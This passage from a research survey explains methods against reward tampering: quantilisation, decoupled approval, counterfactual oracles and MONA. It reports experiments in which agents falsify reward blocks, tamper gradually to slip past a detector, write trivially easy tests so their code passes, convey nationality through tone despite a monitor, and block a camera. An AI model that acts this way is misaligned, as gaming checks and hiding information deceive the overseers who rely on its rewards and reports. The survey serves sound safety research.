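| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The quantilising agent's intended reward varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.39. Its averages are roughly consistent with the agent settling on the corrupt tile in 15 to 26 percent of runs and on a goal tile in the rest.

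Quantilisation, which picks at random among high-scoring states, still lets the agent's outputs affect its reward in all the same ways. It relies on corrupt states staying rare among those high-scoring states, whatever the agent does. A quantilising coding agent that had found a dozen ways to falsify a test and one way to fix the bug would usually falsify the test.

### Scoring an action the agent may not have taken

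*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies decoupling to actions instead of states. Its agents learn from approval, an overseer's score for how good an action is. The score accounts for the action's long-term consequences, so training can be myopic, maximizing only the immediate score. But if an agent requests approval for the action it has just taken, that action may already have altered the score.

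Decoupled approval separates the two:

1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws an action a and a query k independently from the same policy.
3. It carries out a and asks the overseer about k.
4. It receives a score d, which a may have altered.
5. Training uses d to change the probability of k.

The update to the policy's parameters θ is:

θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s)

Here α sets the size of the update, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely. Ordinary training on approval uses the same rule with k = a.

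Suppose cleaning deserves a score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. An ordinary agent receives 10 for tampering and 1 for cleaning, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent tampers with probability p, queries about cleaning receive 1 + 10p on average and queries about tampering receive 10p. Cleaning still scores 1 more on average for any p, because the bonus is equally likely to apply to either query.

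The proof relies on the same cancellation. If tampering adds the same amount to the score for every query, the expected update is exactly what it would be with untampered approval, because training can't make every action more likely at once.

### Decoupled approval in REALab

Uesato and colleagues tested this in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar and colleagues built for studying tampering. REALab stores each score as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw like any other object, so the reward signal is not protected. Moving one block falsifies the next score, and moving the other falsifies every score from then on.

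In the main task, small apples were worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to gather the small ones first. An episode counted as tampering if the observed and true feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
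| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure access to the true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent tampering rate probably reflects accidental knocks. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that rate. But myopic training on approval, without decoupling, produced most of the improvement over standard training. The approval agents without decoupling didn't seek out the blocks, and tampered only when they came across them on the way to the apples.

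The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent that it hadn't been trained on. When the detector's output became a penalty, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46 percent of episodes. This failure is relevant to the diamond vault, where the detection experiments used only fixed examples.

The overseer in these experiments was close to ideal. Its scores came from a network trained with secure access to the true rewards, although it did not check for tampering. A human overseer would have to judge actions that nobody had carried out, which can be harder than judging results. Training also took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could score.

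Decoupled approval removes the link from an action to the score for that same action. It assumes that the agent can't influence the overseer's preferences between actions, even if it can raise or lower all the scores together. Uesato and colleagues concede that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only when the overseer is asked about those same actions.

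In the cleaning example, suppose tampering adds 10 only when the query is also about tampering. If tampering occurs with probability p, queries about tampering receive 10p on average and queries about cleaning receive 1, so training favours tampering when p is above 0.1 and cleaning when it is below. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method may keep working if tampering is rare enough in the policy, though they haven't proved it.

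A system's influence over people may often change how they score separately chosen outputs too. For example, once a chat model has made a novelist dependent on praise, asking the novelist to score a separately chosen reply doesn't help, because any reply that consists of praise now gets a higher score.

### Predictions that earn a score only when nobody reads them

A system that answers questions can change the world through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which gets a reward for an answer only if nobody has read it. The procedure has two branches:

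- With some small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system records it, waits for the outcome and scores the answer.
- Otherwise the oracle receives 0 and its episode ends. Only then do people read the answer.

If F is the quantity to predict and o is the oracle's answer, the score can be −(F − o)² when the answer is erased before anyone reads it. The oracle receives no reward when someone reads the answer, so the answer's effect on readers can't change the score. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

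In the paper's experiment, an oracle predicts company profits. If people read the prediction, the profit becomes 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6 if nobody had read anything, a predictor scored on published answers does best by finding a number that makes itself true:

o = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o, so o = 10.5

| Predictor | Prediction | Profit once people read it |
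|---|---|---|
| Scored on published answers | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Counterfactual oracle | 6 | 7.8 |

The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to inflate the profit, but its published prediction is wrong by 1.8. In the experiment, its error fell to zero on erased answers but stayed well above zero on published ones. It may therefore be a poor choice for someone who wants to know what will actually happen.

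The counterfactual oracle is more useful for warnings. Suppose a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing if nobody makes a prediction, but would certainly fail if a predictor announced that it would. A predictor scored on published answers could get a perfect score by announcing the failure. The counterfactual oracle would answer 5 percent.

This design produces little feedback because only erased answers are scored. If 1 answer in 100 is erased, collecting 500 scored answers takes about 50,000 questions. Erasing half the answers would cut this to about 1,000 questions, but users would lose half of what they asked for. They also can't ask a second oracle after an erasure, because the first could anticipate that they would read the second's answer, and its prediction would then no longer describe a world in which users read no answer.

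The design prevents a published answer from affecting the oracle's score. The oracle must not be able to influence the erasures, the automatic scorer or the scorer's source of information. The scorer must also be able to check the answer after an erasure. For example, the oracle can be asked whether a medical treatment will work only if people are willing to test the treatment without having seen its prediction.

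*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning. Users then don't have to lose any real answers, but the predictions depend on how well that model represents a world where nobody reads them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also considered letting people read every answer but restricting the oracle to a short list of safe ones. An answer can still affect its own score under this design, so the oracle could favour one that comes true because it was given. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against questions where naming a possibility makes it likely.

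### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

A robot or a coding agent can't keep its outputs hidden, because its job is to change things. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the method proposed in *MONA*. It lets each action have its effects but credits the action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which is a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Like context swapping for recommenders, the method tries to stop an agent from being rewarded later for a change it makes now. Unlike purely myopic training, it can still teach the agent to prepare for later steps, provided the overseer can see why the preparation is useful.

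The gridworld Camera Dropbox has two boxes, a hole and a camera. The designer wants only one box in the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn almost twice as much.

Suppose the intended route takes 5 steps and earns a total reward of 0.95, while blocking the camera and then delivering both boxes takes 16 steps and earns 1.84. Ordinary training favours the second plan. Suppose instead that the approval for each step is the reward still to come if the agent follows the intended route from its new position. A step towards the hole leaves 4 steps to go, worth 0.96, while a step towards the camera leaves 6, worth 0.94. The agent therefore heads for the hole, even if the overseer has never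 thought of blocking the camera.

In the experiment, the fully myopic agent delivered one box, while agents trained with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera. With noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, agents trained with some intermediate horizon performed well without blocking the camera.

### Two tests with language models

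The researchers also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on two tasks, each with two steps. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training led the model to write correct but very easy tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less observed reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

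In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model described identical finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and used that tone to decide. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

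The monitor, which penalised mentions of nationality, may not have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet the model still conveyed it through tone. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before training.

In both tasks, the observed reward that MONA gave up came from behaviour nobody wanted, but in other tasks it will sometimes give up useful behaviour. The researchers' example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Expert players at first took the move for a blunder, and an overseer who couldn't see its point wouldn't have approved it. If approval were based on perfect foresight, MONA could find the best policy. If approval accurately reflected the results an expert would go on to achieve, MONA would do at least as well as the expert.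 Beyond that, its performance depends on how much better people are at judging a plan than at coming up with one. The researchers don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

### What the overseer must not learn from outcomes

MONA doesn't credit an action with the rewards of later steps. The agent must not be able to influence the overseer's approval of an action, so the overseer can't base that approval on what the action actually led to. To test this, the researchers based the approval for each loan summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading it. The agent couldn't coordinate with its later self, but it learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy, and applicants' nationality again influenced the decisions.

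Consulting better forecasters can cause a similar problem. If the overseer set up a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden clue in a summary and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders' forecast was high.

Rewarding an agent based on an overseer's forecast conflicts with the remedy in *RLHS*, which asks people to judge advice after seeing a simulation of how it turns out. Judging by hindsight rewards the agent for arranging outcomes that look good. Whether to use forecasts or hindsight depends on whether the larger risk is an overseer who forecasts badly or an agent that can manipulate what the overseer sees afterwards.

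MONA doesn't prevent tampering that increases reward within a single step. A model can flatter its user, persuade the overseer that a bad action is promising, or write code that detects each test and returns the expected answer. The researchers advise making the steps small enough for an overseer to judge, but admit that this could be a severe constraint for very capable systems. Selection after training is another weak point. If a developer trained many agents with MONA and kept those with the highest total reward over whole episodes, the selection would be an outer loop like those that revealed hidden incentives in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

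A follow-up from 2026 shows how much depends on the approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, compared neural-network agents on the camera task:

| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

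The figures for the first two rows come from data Google DeepMind released, so they confirm the published result but do not independently replicate it. Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the learned approval.

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that rarely completes the task may not have learned enough to exploit the camera. The classifier for hacking also needs examples of the hack, so somebody must already have discovered it. With ideal approval, MONA worked even though the overseer didn't know the hack, but Heath's experiment doesn't show whether it would also work with a learned overseer that didn't know the hack.
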